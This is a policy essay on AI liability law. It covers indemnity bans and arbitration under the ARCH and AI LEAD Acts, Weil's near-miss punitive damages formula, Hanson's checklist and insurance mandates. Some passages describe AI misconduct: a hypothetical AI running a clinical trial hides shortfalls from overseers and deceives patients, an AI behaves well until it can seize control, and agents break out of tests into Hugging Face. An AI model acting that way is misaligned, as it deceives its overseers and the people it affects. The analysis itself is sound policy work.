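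The ARCH wording would also void some promises that help victims. Suppose a parent company that doesn't manage its AI subsidiary promises to pay the subsidiary's debts. The parent isn't a frontier developer under the Act, so its promise is void too. Two additional sentences would fix both mistakes:

> Paragraph (2) does not void an insurance, reinsurance or surety contract, or a promise by an owner or affiliate of a frontier AI developer to pay that developer's liabilities. A provision requiring a customer to buy insurance for a frontier AI developer's liability under this Act is void.

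Without the second sentence, a developer could make each customer buy a policy that covered the developer, which would shift much of the cost back to the customer. The sentence voids the customer's obligation to buy such a policy but leaves any policy the customer has already bought in force, so victims could still collect.

Even with this fix, a ban on indemnities could raise premiums slightly. An insurer that pays a claim normally takes over the policyholder's rights against others, and those rights would no longer include an indemnity from the deployer.

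### What "unreasonably limits" permits

The AI LEAD Act doesn't define what makes a limit on liability unreasonable. Suppose a retailer pays a developer $300,000 a year, and a defect in the model costs the retailer $50 million in lost stock and sales. If the contract capped the developer's liability at 12 months of fees, the retailer could recover only 0.6% of its loss. The retailer would call the cap unreasonable, while the developer would argue that such caps are standard in software contracts, that the price reflects them, and that the retailer could have bought insurance.

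The developer might well win, because the section's heading is "Unconscionable liability limitations" and courts rarely find a contract between two businesses unconscionable. The Uniform Commercial Code, which most states have adopted for sales of goods, treats a limit on consequential damages for personal injury from consumer goods as presumptively unconscionable, but not a limit on commercial losses. A court that borrowed this distinction would let developers cap most of what they owe business customers.

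That may be a sensible result, but the bill should make it explicit. For example:

> A limit on liability is unreasonable if it applies to death or bodily injury, or if it reduces a business's recovery for other harm below its actual loss or ten times the fees it paid in the previous year, whichever is less.

The retailer would then recover at least $3 million. The multiple of ten is arbitrary, but both sides could calculate the limit before signing and decide how much insurance to buy.

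### Why a state can't simply ban arbitration

The Federal Arbitration Act makes arbitration agreements in contracts involving interstate commerce enforceable, except on grounds that apply to contracts generally, such as fraud. It overrides state laws that single out arbitration. In *Marmet Health Care Center v. Brown* (2012), the US Supreme Court rejected a West Virginia rule that barred enforcement of pre-injury agreements to arbitrate personal injury or wrongful death claims against nursing homes. The arbitration part of ARCH section 7(c)(1) would probably fail for the same reason if a victim had agreed to arbitrate.

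Congress can make exceptions to the Federal Arbitration Act, so the AI LEAD Act could exempt claims from it, which a state law can't do. But in *CompuCredit v. Greenwood* (2012), the Supreme Court enforced an arbitration agreement even though the consumer statute at issue voided waivers of its protections, because that statute didn't clearly override the Arbitration Act. Section 201 of the AI LEAD Act doesn't use the word "arbitration". Its ban on language that "proscribes any forum" probably covers a clause that keeps customers out of court, but naming arbitration would make that much harder to dispute.

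The problem matters less for strangers, because people generally don't have to arbitrate unless they agreed to. If a model disables a power grid and patients die in hospitals that never used the model, their families can normally sue in court. A state attorney general, who hasn't agreed to the developer's terms either, can enforce the ARCH Act in court.

However, a bystander hurt in an accident may still have an account with the developer. In 2024, Disney argued that a widower had to arbitrate a claim over his wife's death after a meal at a Disney World restaurant, partly because he had once signed up for the Disney+ streaming service. It dropped the argument after public criticism. A developer with hundreds of millions of users could make a similar argument. GovBuddy's *SB 82* describes a California measure that limits dispute terms in a consumer contract to disputes over the goods or services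 that the contract provides. If a court decided that such a rule targeted arbitration, federal law might override it too.

Arbitration could also weaken the ban on indemnities. Anthropic's American customers agree to arbitrate in San Francisco under California law. If Rhode Island enacted the ARCH Act and California didn't, Anthropic could demand an indemnity from a Rhode Island hospital in that arbitration. The Act makes the indemnity unenforceable "in any court of this State", but an arbitrator isn't a Rhode Island court. The Act's rule against choosing another state's law applies only to "claims under this Act", and a demand for an indemnity is a contract claim. The drafters should make the enacting state's law govern any demand for an indemnity from a business located in that state. That rule would apply equally in court and in arbitration, so it would have a better chance of surviving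 a legal challenge than a ban on arbitration.

### What developers could still do

A developer that can't obtain an indemnity can still charge more for risky uses, restrict them or refuse them. A customer that pays the higher price bears a known cost each year instead of risking bankruptcy. These responses are mostly desirable because they make risky uses more expensive or less common.

The ARCH Act also lets frontier developers indemnify each other. A developer that licenses its model to another can require the licensee to cover all of the licensor's liability, even though the Act would otherwise divide the damages by causal contribution. Victims could still collect everything from either company, so the agreement would affect them mainly if one company couldn't pay. Both companies can probably judge the risk well enough to agree to this, so there is little reason to forbid it.

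### When a ban wastes money

The economic objection to these bans is that two well-informed companies will usually assign a risk to whichever can reduce it more cheaply. Suppose a chemical company with $5 billion in assets uses a model to run a plant, and each year there is a 0.2% chance that a model error will cause a $2 billion explosion. The expected harm is $4 million a year, and the company could halve that by installing an independent shutdown system for $500,000 a year.

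With an enforceable indemnity, the company bears the expected harm, so it buys the shutdown system. The yearly cost is $500,000 for the system and $2 million for the remaining harm. Under a ban, the developer pays for the harm and adds $4 million to its price, the expected yearly harm without the system. If the developer can't tell whether the company has a working system, installing one earns the company no discount. Leaving aside its own losses and any negligence claim against it, the company then has no reason to buy the system, and the ban wastes $1.5 million a year.

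The waste is smaller if the developer can inspect the system. If inspection costs $200,000 a year, the developer can make the system a condition of sale and charge for only $2 million in expected harm, so the ban costs only the $200,000 a year spent on inspection.

The opposite problem arises when the danger is in the model. Suppose 200 hospitals use the same medication checker, which has a 0.2% annual chance of an error causing $2 billion in harm, or $10 million at each hospital. The developer could halve that chance with $500,000 of extra testing a year, saving the public an expected $2 million a year. If every hospital has agreed to indemnify the developer and can pay its $10 million, the testing saves the developer nothing. Each hospital would save $10,000 a year in expected damages and might pay extra for a better-tested model, but it can't tell which models are better tested.

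Deployers can't inspect the model, so they can't judge the risk they accept when they indemnify its developer. This is a better argument for a ban than unequal bargaining power, which supporters often cite. Even a monopolist would rather keep a risk that it can reduce cheaply, and charge customers for doing so, provided that they understand what the indemnity would cost them. A start-up that clicks "I agree" to buy $2,000 of access a month probably doesn't understand that cost.

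Indemnities also do little to encourage care when the deployer can't pay large damages awards. If the chemical company had only $100 million, the $500,000 shutdown system would save it at most $100,000 a year, so the company wouldn't buy it. The developer would still pay for nearly all the harm.

### Similar bans in other industries

Most American states restrict indemnities in construction contracts. Owners and general contractors used to make subcontractors promise to pay for accidents, including those the owner or general contractor had caused. Some states void such a promise only if the party it protects was solely at fault. Others, including New York, void it to the extent that the protected party's negligence contributed to the accident, but let a subcontractor promise to pay for its own share.

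Legislatures wrote many of these laws with insurance in mind. Rhode Island's construction statute, for example, leaves people free to buy insurance for their own protection. The ARCH Act has no similar exception, which gives an insurer another reason to argue that the omission was deliberate.

Construction companies responded to these bans by requiring subcontractors to add the companies to the subcontractors' insurance policies. Some states, including Texas, then restricted that practice. Louisiana's ban on certain oilfield indemnities has led to a similar dispute, and federal courts there have let oil companies be covered under a contractor's policy if they pay the full cost. AI developers would probably try the same approach, so a new statute should address it from the start.

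It is much less clear whether these laws have made building sites or oilfields safer. The comparison with AI is also imperfect. A general contractor can check whether the scaffolding is secure, but a hospital can't inspect a model's training in the same way, so the case for protecting deployers is stronger, at least when the model itself is the problem.

The more limited construction statutes suggest a compromise that would keep an indemnity in the chemical plant example but not in the hospital example:

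> Paragraph (2) does not void a customer's promise to pay for harm to the extent that the customer's own negligence caused it, if the customer has more than $1 billion in net assets.

This would give a large customer a reason to install the shutdown system if a reasonable plant operator would have one. The companies would again argue about reasonable care, but only with each other, and victims could collect from the developer without waiting for the outcome. A smaller customer would still not have to indemnify the developer even if it had been careless, so the developer would still need to control that risk through prices, inspections or usage limits.

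## Punitive damages for near misses

A ban on indemnities stops a developer from passing its liability to customers, but it can't make the developer pay more than it has. Suppose a developer with $20 billion in assets releases a model with a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a $2 trillion disaster. The public's expected loss is $2 billion, and the developer's is $20 million. A $200 million safeguard that halved the chance would save the public $1 billion but the developer only $10 million, so the developer has no financial reason to buy it.

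In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil proposes charging the developer for the risk of a disaster before one happens. The charge would follow a near miss, which is a smaller harm that a court can compensate and that reveals a risk of a much larger one. The developer would compensate the victims and also pay punitive damages for the disaster it risked. Harvard College (2026) lists a February talk in which Weil was still presenting the idea, and Ramakrishnan cites a version due out in 2027 as *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*.

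Weil's argument starts from harms for which no one could ever collect damages. Human extinction would leave no one to bring a lawsuit, and a lesser catastrophe might destroy the courts or, in his example in Noema, kill a million people and bankrupt the developer. A court can therefore charge a developer for the risk of such harms only after a smaller incident, while the developer is still solvent.

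Economists already defend punitive damages on similar grounds. If victims successfully sue a polluter only one time in four, the polluter should pay four times the harm when they do, so that on average it pays for all the harm it causes. A. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell made this case in 1998. In the AXRP podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil concedes that courts have not followed their advice and probably won't follow his.

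### The clinical trial

In Weil's main example, a company puts an AI system in charge of a clinical trial for a risky new drug. When the system can't recruit enough people honestly, it hides the shortfall from the humans overseeing the trial and deceives or coerces patients into taking part. Some of these patients fall ill and sue.

Weil thinks the public was lucky in this case. The system may have had no goal beyond finishing the trial, or it may have planned over too short a period to hide its behaviour for long. But the developer presumably thought the system was safe, so the developer could not have been confident that any failure would be this mild. Weil accepts that the developer may not have risked anything much worse if it could show that it had good reason to expect the system to have only narrow goals, but he doubts that many developers could show this.

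### The formula

Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives the punitive award to one plaintiff as

S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA).

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| N | Expected harm, from the developer's conduct, that no court could make it pay for | $2 billion |
| CP | The plaintiff's compensatory damages | $4 million |
| CT | Total compensable harm from the same conduct | $40 million |
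| EP | Elasticity of the uninsurable risk with respect to the plaintiff's injury | Equal to EA |
| EA | Average elasticity across all the compensable harms | Equal to EP |

The elasticity measures how much precautions against an injury also reduce the risk of catastrophe. If precautions that halve the plaintiff's expected injury also halve the catastrophic risk, the elasticity is 1. If they cut that risk by only 10%, it is 0.2.

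In the example, N is a 1-in-1,000 chance of a $2 trillion loss, and the plaintiff suffered a tenth of the compensable harm. The award is

$2 billion × ($4 million / $40 million) × 1 = $200 million,

which is fifty times the plaintiff's compensation. If the plaintiff's injury has only half the average elasticity, EP / EA is 0.5 and the award falls to $100 million, or 25 times compensation. The developer doesn't keep the other $100 million. The formula divides a fixed total of N among the victims, so the others receive more.

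A statute that copied the formula word for word could therefore impose full punitive damages for harms that have little to do with catastrophe, because EP / EA compares victims only with each other. Suppose a model's only victims fell off ladders after following its bad advice, and preventing those falls would barely affect the risk of catastrophe. Every victim's elasticity would be tiny, but EP / EA would still be 1, and the developer would owe the full $2 billion. Weil intends punitive damages only for harms that are correlated with uninsurable risks, so a statute should require a substantial connection between the harm and those risks before the formula applies.

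Drafters also need to settle what CT means. Weil defines it as expected harm, but then says that estimating it only requires working out how much harm the system actually did. These can be very different. Suppose the deception in the clinical trial had a one-in-four chance of happening and did $40 million of harm when it happened. If CT is the actual harm of $40 million, the developer pays $2 billion one time in four, or $500 million on average, which is only a quarter of N. If CT is the expected harm of $10 million, the developer pays $8 billion one time in four, which averages the full $2 billion. The second version gives the right incentive, but it raises the award for the plaintiff with $4 million in compensation to $800 million, or 200 times compensation.

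### What a statute would have to change

Courts normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, which Weil describes as roughly gross negligence. A careful developer would therefore owe none, even under strict liability. Ramakrishnan thinks existing law already covers some of these cases, because a developer that released a dangerous model and then argued that it could not have reduced the danger "would invite a punitive damages award". But this wouldn't cover a developer that had reasonably judged the remaining risk to be one in a million.

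Trout (2024) objects in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* that Weil's use of punitive damages is unprecedented and would need a major shift across all of tort law. A statute can avoid that shift by dropping the recklessness requirement only for AI, and it can take effect before the first case. Weil explains in Cognitive Revolution's *Liability for AI Harms* that courts can't announce their policies in advance, so developers might make their most important decisions before any judge rules.

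The statute must allow damages for harm that never occurred and specify how to value that harm. In almost every state, wrongful-death damages leave out the value of life to the person who died. Weil points out that, taken literally, this rule would make the damages for quick and painless human extinction zero. He would accept the figure of about $10 million per life that American regulators use.

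The statute must also define which risks are uninsurable. Weil told AXRP that insurance policies tend to cover losses only up to about $10 billion. He would start with a low threshold and let a developer raise it by proving that it could buy more cover. Losses below the threshold would count only towards ordinary compensation.

A jury would estimate N after hearing experts for both sides. Weil thinks the estimate should be the one a reasonable person would have made when the developer trained or deployed the model, using the information the developer had or should have had. An estimate made as of a date after the near miss would be distorted in both directions. The near miss makes the model look more dangerous than it seemed at the time, but it also makes a catastrophe less likely, because the developer will probably withdraw the model. Weil accepts that the way a model failed can still be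 evidence of what its developer should have known.

Tests of the model could supply some of the numbers. For each route to catastrophe, evaluators would estimate the chance that the model was capable of taking it and the chance that a capable model would do so. If those chances were 10% and 1%, and the loss would be $2 trillion, that route would add $2 billion to N. Weil calls the sum over all tested routes a lower bound, because evaluators may not have tested every route.

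Finally, the statute must specify who receives the punitive damages. A patient with $4 million in losses doesn't need another $200 million, and an award that large could attract weak claims. The developer's incentive is the same whoever receives the payment, so Weil suggests putting part of it into an AI safety fund. Indiana already sends 75% of punitive damages to the state. But under such a rule, a patient who won a $204 million judgment, including compensation, would keep only $54 million. Any settlement between those two figures would leave both the patient and the developer better off, and the fund would get nothing.

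A clause that dealt with all of this might read:

> (1) A frontier developer that is liable for harm caused by its model shall also pay punitive damages if precautions against that harm would have substantially reduced the risk of an uninsurable catastrophe. The claimant need not prove malice, recklessness or negligence. (2) The jury shall estimate the uninsurable loss that a reasonable developer would have expected when it trained or released the model, given what this developer knew or should have known. The jury shall not raise its estimate merely because the harm occurred. (3) The punitive award is that loss, multiplied by the claimant's share of the compensable harm that a reasonable developer would have expected, and adjusted for how closely the claimant's injury is connected to the risk of catastrophe. (4) The claimant receives one quarter of the award and the AI safety fund receives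 the rest. A settlement does not release the fund's share unless the court approves.

### The Supreme Court's limits

Due process under the US Constitution limits punitive damages, and this clause would probably exceed those limits. In *BMW v. Gore* (1996), a buyer lost $4,000 because BMW had not told him that it had repainted his new car. The Alabama courts upheld $2 million in punitive damages, which the US Supreme Court found grossly excessive. It told courts to consider how reprehensible the conduct was, the ratio of punitive damages to the actual or potential harm, and the civil penalties for similar misconduct.

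In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Court tightened the limit on the ratio of punitive to compensatory damages. It rejected $145 million in punitive damages against $1 million in compensation, and said that few awards above a single-digit ratio would satisfy due process. At nine times compensation, the plaintiff with $4 million in compensatory damages could collect $36 million in punitive damages instead of $200 million. All the victims together could collect $360 million, or 18% of N. The award would also be harder to justify if the developer had been careful, because courts consider how reprehensible the defendant's conduct was.

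Supporters could answer that the Court takes potential harm into account. In *TXO v. Alliance Resources* (1993), it upheld $10 million in punitive damages where the actual loss was $19,000, partly because the defendant's scheme could have cost the victim millions. The main opinion quoted an example in which a man fires wildly into a crowd and breaks only a $10 pair of glasses, yet a jury could reasonably make him pay thousands. Weil's reasoning is very close to this, although a strictly liable developer, unlike the gunman, may not have been reckless.

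*Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007) ruled out most of that argument. A jury had awarded a smoker's widow $79.5 million in punitive damages, and the Court held that a jury may not use such damages to punish a defendant for injuring people outside the case. It added that "potential harm" in its earlier cases meant potential harm to the plaintiff. In Weil's formula, almost all of N is potential harm to other people. If the $2 billion risk fell equally on 340 million Americans, the plaintiff's share would be about $6.

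Weil hopes that a statute would help by giving developers advance warning. It might, since fair notice was one of the Court's concerns in *Gore*. But notice doesn't change the ratio of punitive to compensatory damages, and it doesn't make other people's potential losses count as the plaintiff's.

A fixed sum in the statute would be more likely to survive constitutional review than a jury's estimate. In a 1919 case, a railway had overcharged two passengers by 66 cents each, and the Supreme Court let each of them collect a $75 statutory penalty, more than a hundred times the loss. The Court said that a legislature may set such a sum to fit the public wrong, as long as it isn't wholly disproportionate and obviously unreasonable. Many lower courts still apply this test, rather than the one from *Gore*, to damages fixed by statute. But the clause above fixes only a method, so the amount would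 still depend on the jury's estimate of N.

A civil penalty looks safer still. The state would sue on behalf of the public, so it could count the risk to everyone. The Constitution's ban on excessive fines would apply, but courts would compare the penalty with the gravity of the offence, not with one victim's loss. A judge could also set the amount, so juries would not have to estimate N. However, enforcement would depend on the attorney general, whereas a patient who stands to win $50 million has a strong incentive to sue. The safety fund in the draft clause might make the ban on excessive fines apply to punitive damages anyway, since the Supreme Court has ruled the ban out for such damages only where the government takes no share.

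A tax on every release would also charge developers for risk without a victim, but Weil, who used to advocate a carbon tax, told AXRP that this works less well for AI than for carbon. Every tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage, but two models of the same size can differ greatly in how dangerous they are, and nobody can yet measure the danger reliably before release. Punitive damages follow a failure, which gives the court at least some evidence of how dangerous the model is.

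### Hanson's checklist

The economist Robin Hanson proposed a more mechanical rule in a 2023 blog post, *Foom Liability*. ("Foom" is slang for an AI suddenly improving itself far beyond human control.) His formula for the damages a developer owes is

D = (M + H) × Fᵏ,

where H is the harm to the victims, M and F are numbers that the legislature chooses, and k is how many of eight warning signs contributed to the harm. The signs include self-improvement, intentional deception, theft, negligent monitoring by the owner and a fight with the owner for control.

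Suppose M is $1 million and F is 2. A $4 million injury that involved three signs would cost the developer $40 million, and a fourth sign would raise that to $80 million. In the clinical trial, the deception is clear, but it is debatable whether the owner monitored the system negligently. A finding of negligence would by itself double the amount the developer owes.

Weil told AXRP that Hanson wanted to limit the discretion of judges and juries. Weil objects that many of the signs are matters of degree, that there is no good reason to weight them equally, and that the result is only loosely related to the risk. These criticisms are fair, but a developer could roughly predict what it would owe under Hanson's rule, and a court could review a fixed schedule more easily than an open-ended estimate. Weil would welcome a simple formula that approximated his own, and says a legislature could write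 it into the statute, but he doesn't think anyone knows enough to produce one yet.

### Can a jury estimate N?

Trout expects courts' estimates to be ad hoc and highly variable, and to miss much of the available information. He would prefer the government to insure developers and charge them fees based on expert surveys.

The least certain estimates would affect the award most. In an illustration Weil gave on AXRP, a system has a one in 10,000 chance of causing a million deaths and a one in a million chance of wiping out humanity. At $10 million per life, the first risk is worth $1 billion and the second is worth $80 billion, even if the jury counts only the 8 billion people now alive. If the defence's expert puts the chance of extinction at one in 100 million, N falls from $81 billion to $1.8 billion. No experiment could show which expert was right. At the higher figure, the developer in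 the opening example would go bankrupt after paying about a quarter of the award, so even the award for a near miss would be too large to collect in full.

Weil replies that juries already put numbers on things like pain and suffering, and that their estimates only have to follow the risk roughly, without a consistent bias. If one jury sets N too high and another too low, a developer will still expect to pay about the right amount. He writes in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that every policy on AI risk depends on some estimate of that risk. He told AXRP that a regulator has a harder job, because it must also decide what developers should do about the risk.

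His point about errors cancelling out holds only if the developer can pay the largest awards. Suppose N is $2 billion and juries are equally likely to set it at zero or at $4 billion. A developer with $20 billion pays $2 billion on average, as it should, but one with $2 billion pays only $1 billion.

The estimates must also fall when a developer makes its model safer. If juries put N at $2 billion for every frontier model, they might be right on average, but a developer that halved its own risk would save nothing in punitive damages. Trout calls the signal to developers oblique and noisy, and suggests they might find lawyers a less risky investment than safety. For example, spending $20 million on expert witnesses after a near miss might reduce the jury's estimate by $500 million. The developer in the opening example would gain from its $200 million safeguard only if the jury believed the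 safeguard had worked.

Some developers also think the risk of catastrophe is negligible, so they would not expect to pay damages. Weil would rely on compulsory insurance to bring in a more cautious decision-maker.

### Getting rid of the warnings

A developer could avoid punitive damages by preventing near misses without preventing catastrophes. For example, it might train a model not to deceive patients in clinical trials but leave it willing to deceive people in other settings. Weil told AXRP that he worries about this. His formula is meant to discourage it, because reducing the small harms leaves N unchanged, but he accepts that a developer would avoid punitive damages if it eliminated those harms altogether.

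The definition of CT affects how much a developer gains by merely making near misses rarer. Suppose training cuts the chance of the clinical trial failure from 25% to 5% but leaves the catastrophic risk unchanged. If CT is the actual harm, the developer's expected punitive damages fall from $500 million to $100 million. If CT is the expected harm, they should stay at $2 billion, because the award for a failure rises to $40 billion. But a developer with $20 billion could pay only half of that award, so its expected payment would fall to $1 billion.

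Hiding a near miss may cost a developer less than preventing one. The developer could settle quickly with the patients in exchange for their silence, or avoid studying what went wrong. Ramakrishnan argues that any liability discourages developers from investigating and disclosing risks, and that strict liability only partly solves this because evidence of fault can still lead to punitive damages. Under Weil's rule, a test result showing a tenfold greater risk could raise the award tenfold.

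Ramakrishnan suggests extra damages against developers that fail to discover and disclose an incident, or that never hired independent evaluators. Both additions would fit well with the draft clause. The statute could also let the jury assume the highest credible estimate of N if the developer never had its model independently tested. Ramakrishnan doubts that such changes would be enough, and wants regulators or neutral experts to check developers' work before anyone is hurt.

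He also warns that after an accident, a developer that expects a ruinous judgment may "gamble for resurrection" by rushing out a riskier and more profitable model, since it would otherwise lose everything. Punitive damages of several billion dollars would put more developers in that position. A court could reduce the temptation by spreading the payments over several years, or by ordering the developer to suspend releases until it had paid.

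### Dangers that give no warning

Some catastrophes may happen without a near miss first. An AI system capable enough to take control might behave well until it could succeed, and a terrorist might use a model to make a new pathogen. Trout doubts that courts will easily find harms that correlate with uninsurable risks. Weil told AXRP that he doesn't know how common near misses will be, and that other policies are needed for dangers that are unlikely to produce any.

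He points out that the near misses need not actually happen, because developers who think a dangerous model would probably cause a smaller accident first already have a reason to make it safer. One or two likely near misses per dangerous model would be enough in principle. The interviewer, Daniel Filan, thought ten would be much better than one, because the errors of individual juries would average out.

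*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* (2025) observed that frontier AI was not yet causing frequent disasters, so its risks in practice resembled those of rare events. The intrusions of summer 2026 make near misses look less hypothetical. They show that AI agents can break out of tests and do limited damage before anyone stops them, but they can't show that similar warnings would precede the worst harms.

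### Adding the rule to the current drafts

Neither the ARCH Act nor either Rhode Island bill contains a near-miss provision. The Future of Life Institute's summary of the ARCH Act lists class actions and civil penalties as means of enforcement, but not punitive damages. Adding a near-miss provision to the Act would accomplish little, because its severity threshold excludes most near misses. For instance, a few hundred sick patients would fall short of the 500 required.

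The clause would fit better in the Rhode Island bills because they have no threshold. Weil helped design the first of them, so the clause may have been omitted because he thought it could not pass. He told AXRP that many of the state legislators he had spoken to were afraid of opposing the technology industry, and that legislatures almost never make it easier to sue. He is more hopeful about a future time when politicians are considering outright bans on frontier training, because making developers pay for their risks would then look moderate.

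The Hugging Face intrusion shows how much the clause could add to a developer's liability, and how much of that a constitutional limit might remove. Suppose Hugging Face had a valid strict liability claim, the clean-up cost $2 million, and no one should have expected any more compensable harm than that. If a jury decided that OpenAI should have expected $2 billion in uninsurable harm from its test, the clause would add $2 billion in punitive damages to the $2 million in compensation. A limit of nine times compensation would reduce the punitive damages to $18 million. Because that limit depends on the harm that actually occurred, it would protect a developer most when a test risked great harm but caused little. A civil penalty would avoid this problem, but the ARCH Act caps its penalties at $5 million except in infrastructure cases, so a legislature that wanted to penalize near misses would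 have to raise that cap as well.

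## Insurance mandates and proof of ability to pay

Compensation and punitive damages deter a developer only if it can pay them. A statute can require developers to carry liability insurance, or to prove in some other way that they could pay, before they train or release a model. The ARCH Act and the two Rhode Island bills contain no such requirement.

### What a mandate adds to strict liability

Compulsory insurance gives victims someone to collect from if the developer goes bankrupt. It also brings in the more cautious decision-maker that Weil wants, an insurer that will lose money if the model causes harm.

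Suppose a developer has $500 million in assets, and its model has a 1% chance each year of causing $1 billion in harm. A safeguard costing $3 million a year would halve that chance and reduce the expected harm by $5 million a year. But the developer can lose only $500 million, so the safeguard reduces its own expected loss by $2.5 million a year, and the developer doesn't buy it. Now suppose the law requires $1 billion of cover and the insurer sets the premium equal to the expected loss. The annual premium is $10 million without the safeguard and $5 million with it, so the developer buys the safeguard.

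This works only if the insurer can tell whether the safeguard is in place. If it can't, it charges the same premium either way, and the safeguard saves the developer nothing. The developer would then turn down even a $2 million safeguard that it would have bought without insurance. Economists call this moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else bears the loss.

A large deductible reduces the problem. The insurer could pay the victims in full and then collect the first $450 million from the developer. Halving the risk would then save the developer $2.25 million a year even if the insurer couldn't tell that the risk had fallen, so the developer would buy the $2 million safeguard. A mandate should therefore make the developer bear as much of the loss as it can pay, with the insurer bearing only the rest.

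An insurance mandate also depends on liability to work. Weil and Mackenzie Arnold (2025), commenting on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, objected to its suggestion that insurance alone could make AI companies bear the costs they impose on others. A company that doesn't expect to be liable has no reason to buy cover. Requiring it to doesn't help, because premiums would no longer reflect the harm the company might cause. If a statute made the developer in the example immune from lawsuits, an insurer could sell it the compulsory $1 billion policy for almost nothing, because nobody could claim on it.

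### What the proposals require

Weil would require more insurance for models with more dangerous capabilities. The amount would depend on the developer's forecast of those capabilities before training and on test results before deployment. A developer could go ahead only if it persuaded an insurer to sell it a policy it could afford.

The Center for AI Policy's 2024 act would leave insurance requirements to a new federal agency. High-concern systems would need separate permits for hardware, training, possession of the weights and deployment. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's section-by-section reading of the act, the agency could make insurance a condition of a permit, and an applicant's plan for obtaining cover would count towards its score. The agency would have to explain any decision to leave out a listed precaution, including insurance. The act does not specify how much cover a developer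 would need.

The Future of Life Institute's ARCH Act does not require developers to carry insurance, and its broad ban on indemnities might even void a policy that a developer buys voluntarily. One of its findings is that no individual victim, deployer or downstream provider can insure against a large AI failure. That is a good reason to make developers liable, but it doesn't establish whether developers can insure themselves. The institute's summary of the Act goes further and says that no insurer could absorb such a loss. If that is true, requiring developers to insure the whole loss would effectively ban frontier development.

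California's proposed ballot initiative 25-0034A1, Oldham's *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act* (2026), has no insurance mandate either. It would charge large AI companies registration fees of up to $5 million and annual assessments of up to $20 million. That money would go into a fund for "exclusive use in administering this Act", not to victims. Companies would have to publish plans for preventing, mitigating or compensating for harm, which could presumably include insurance.

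The initiative's closest equivalent to a proof-of-funds requirement is a rule on job losses. If a state commission had substantial evidence that a company's AI would displace workers, the commission could require the company to pay in advance, and the company would get the money back if the losses didn't occur within three years. A legislature could adapt this rule to require a refundable deposit against catastrophes.

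### What developers can buy in 2026

Much of the insurance industry is moving away from covering AI. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a think tank report by Gregory Allen, reports that more than 60 insurance groups have asked state regulators to let them exclude AI from business policies. The regulators have reportedly approved over 80% of these requests. Standard wording for excluding generative AI from general liability policies became available in January 2026, but some insurers may never use it. AIG, for example, says it has permission to apply an exclusion but no current plans to do so.

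Insurers have kept covering deaths and property damage longer than most other AI risks. CSIS reproduces a 2025 chart that compares 14 kinds of AI risk with eight kinds of business insurance and marks 90 of the 112 combinations as excluded. However, bodily injury and damage to tangible property from AI defects were still insurable under general and product liability policies. These harms matter most for the ARCH Act, so a developer's main obstacle may be getting enough cover, at least until more insurers adopt the exclusions.

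Among specialist insurers, Armilla sells up to $25 million of cover per customer, and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) up to $50 million. The largest policy CSIS mentions for a frontier developer is OpenAI's, which covers emerging AI risks up to $300 million, according to an October 2025 Financial Times report. At $10 million per death, the 100 deaths that meet the ARCH Act's threshold would amount to $1 billion in losses. OpenAI's policy would cover at most 30 of those deaths, AIUC's five and Armilla's two.

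The largest developers can pay far more than their insurers would. Anthropic is paying a $1.5 billion copyright settlement from its own funds, an amount five times the limit of OpenAI's insurance policy. A $1 billion mandate would therefore matter most for start-ups and thinly funded subsidiaries. It would have to be much higher to increase what the largest companies could pay.

Some scholars expect the shortage to pass. Insurance law experts Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argued in May 2026 that worries about insuring AI would prove "either exaggerated or unwarranted", because existing policies pay some AI claims and a specialist market should develop as one did for cyberattacks. *Insuring emerging risks* (2025) also suggests that cover for AI agents could grow. But CSIS says cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature. A statute that took effect in 2027 would have to work with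 the insurance available then.

### Why insurers offer so little

Insurers rely on few of their customers having an accident in the same year. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1% chance each year of a $10 million loss. It expects to pay $100 million a year, and if the losses are independent, the total will almost never exceed $200 million. But if all 1,000 companies use the same model and one flaw would hurt them all, the insurer will pay nothing in most years but has a 1% chance each year of having to pay $10 billion.

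The expected loss is the same whether or not the companies' losses are independent, but the insurer needs $200 million in capital if they are and $10 billion if they aren't. If its investors want a return of 5% a year on that capital, the insurer must earn an extra $10 million a year in the first case and $500 million in the second. The premium per company is then about $110,000 if the losses are independent and $600,000 if they aren't. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon, quoted by CSIS, fears a single developer's mistake that "ends up as 1,000 or 10,000 losses".

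Making the developer liable could make an insurer's exposure easier to measure. An insurer that sells a developer one $300 million policy knows the most it can lose on that policy, whereas an insurer with thousands of ordinary business customers may not know which of them use the same model. A July 2026 report by AIUC and others estimated that over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents came from policies that neither mentioned AI nor charged for it. However, there are too few frontier developers for an insurer to spread the risk among them, so it would have to balance their policies against unrelated risks such as hurricanes and plane crashes.

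Insurers also lack information. Few AI accidents have led to claims, and the losses vary enormously. An airline paid 812 Canadian dollars after its chatbot misled a customer, while an engineering firm lost $25 million to a deepfake of its executives. Developers keep some of their most capable models from the public, so insurers can't test them. Gallagher Re, a reinsurance broker, concluded in a June 2026 analysis that insurers are left to "price uncertainty rather than risk". A mandate could require developers to let any insurer they approach examine the model and its safety tests, under a duty of confidentiality.

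### How much cover, and from when

A statute that requires cover only at deployment acts too late for accidents during testing, such as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test. Weil's training requirement would apply earlier, but it depends on a forecast of what the model will be able to do. Suppose a statute requires $200 million of cover for a model that can do ordinary office work and $1 billion for one that can carry out a major cyberattack on its own. A company expecting the first kind buys $200 million of cover and starts training, but tests halfway through show that the model can already carry out such an attack. Under Weil's outline, the company may not need the larger policy until deployment, although the danger has already begun. The statute should apply the higher requirement as soon as tests find the capability, and stop further training and testing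 until the company has the extra cover.

Under the Center for AI Policy's benchmark tests, developers would measure their own models and would have a financial reason to find them harmless. An insurer has a better reason to find out how dangerous a model is, but it may also fear losing the customer to a less demanding competitor.

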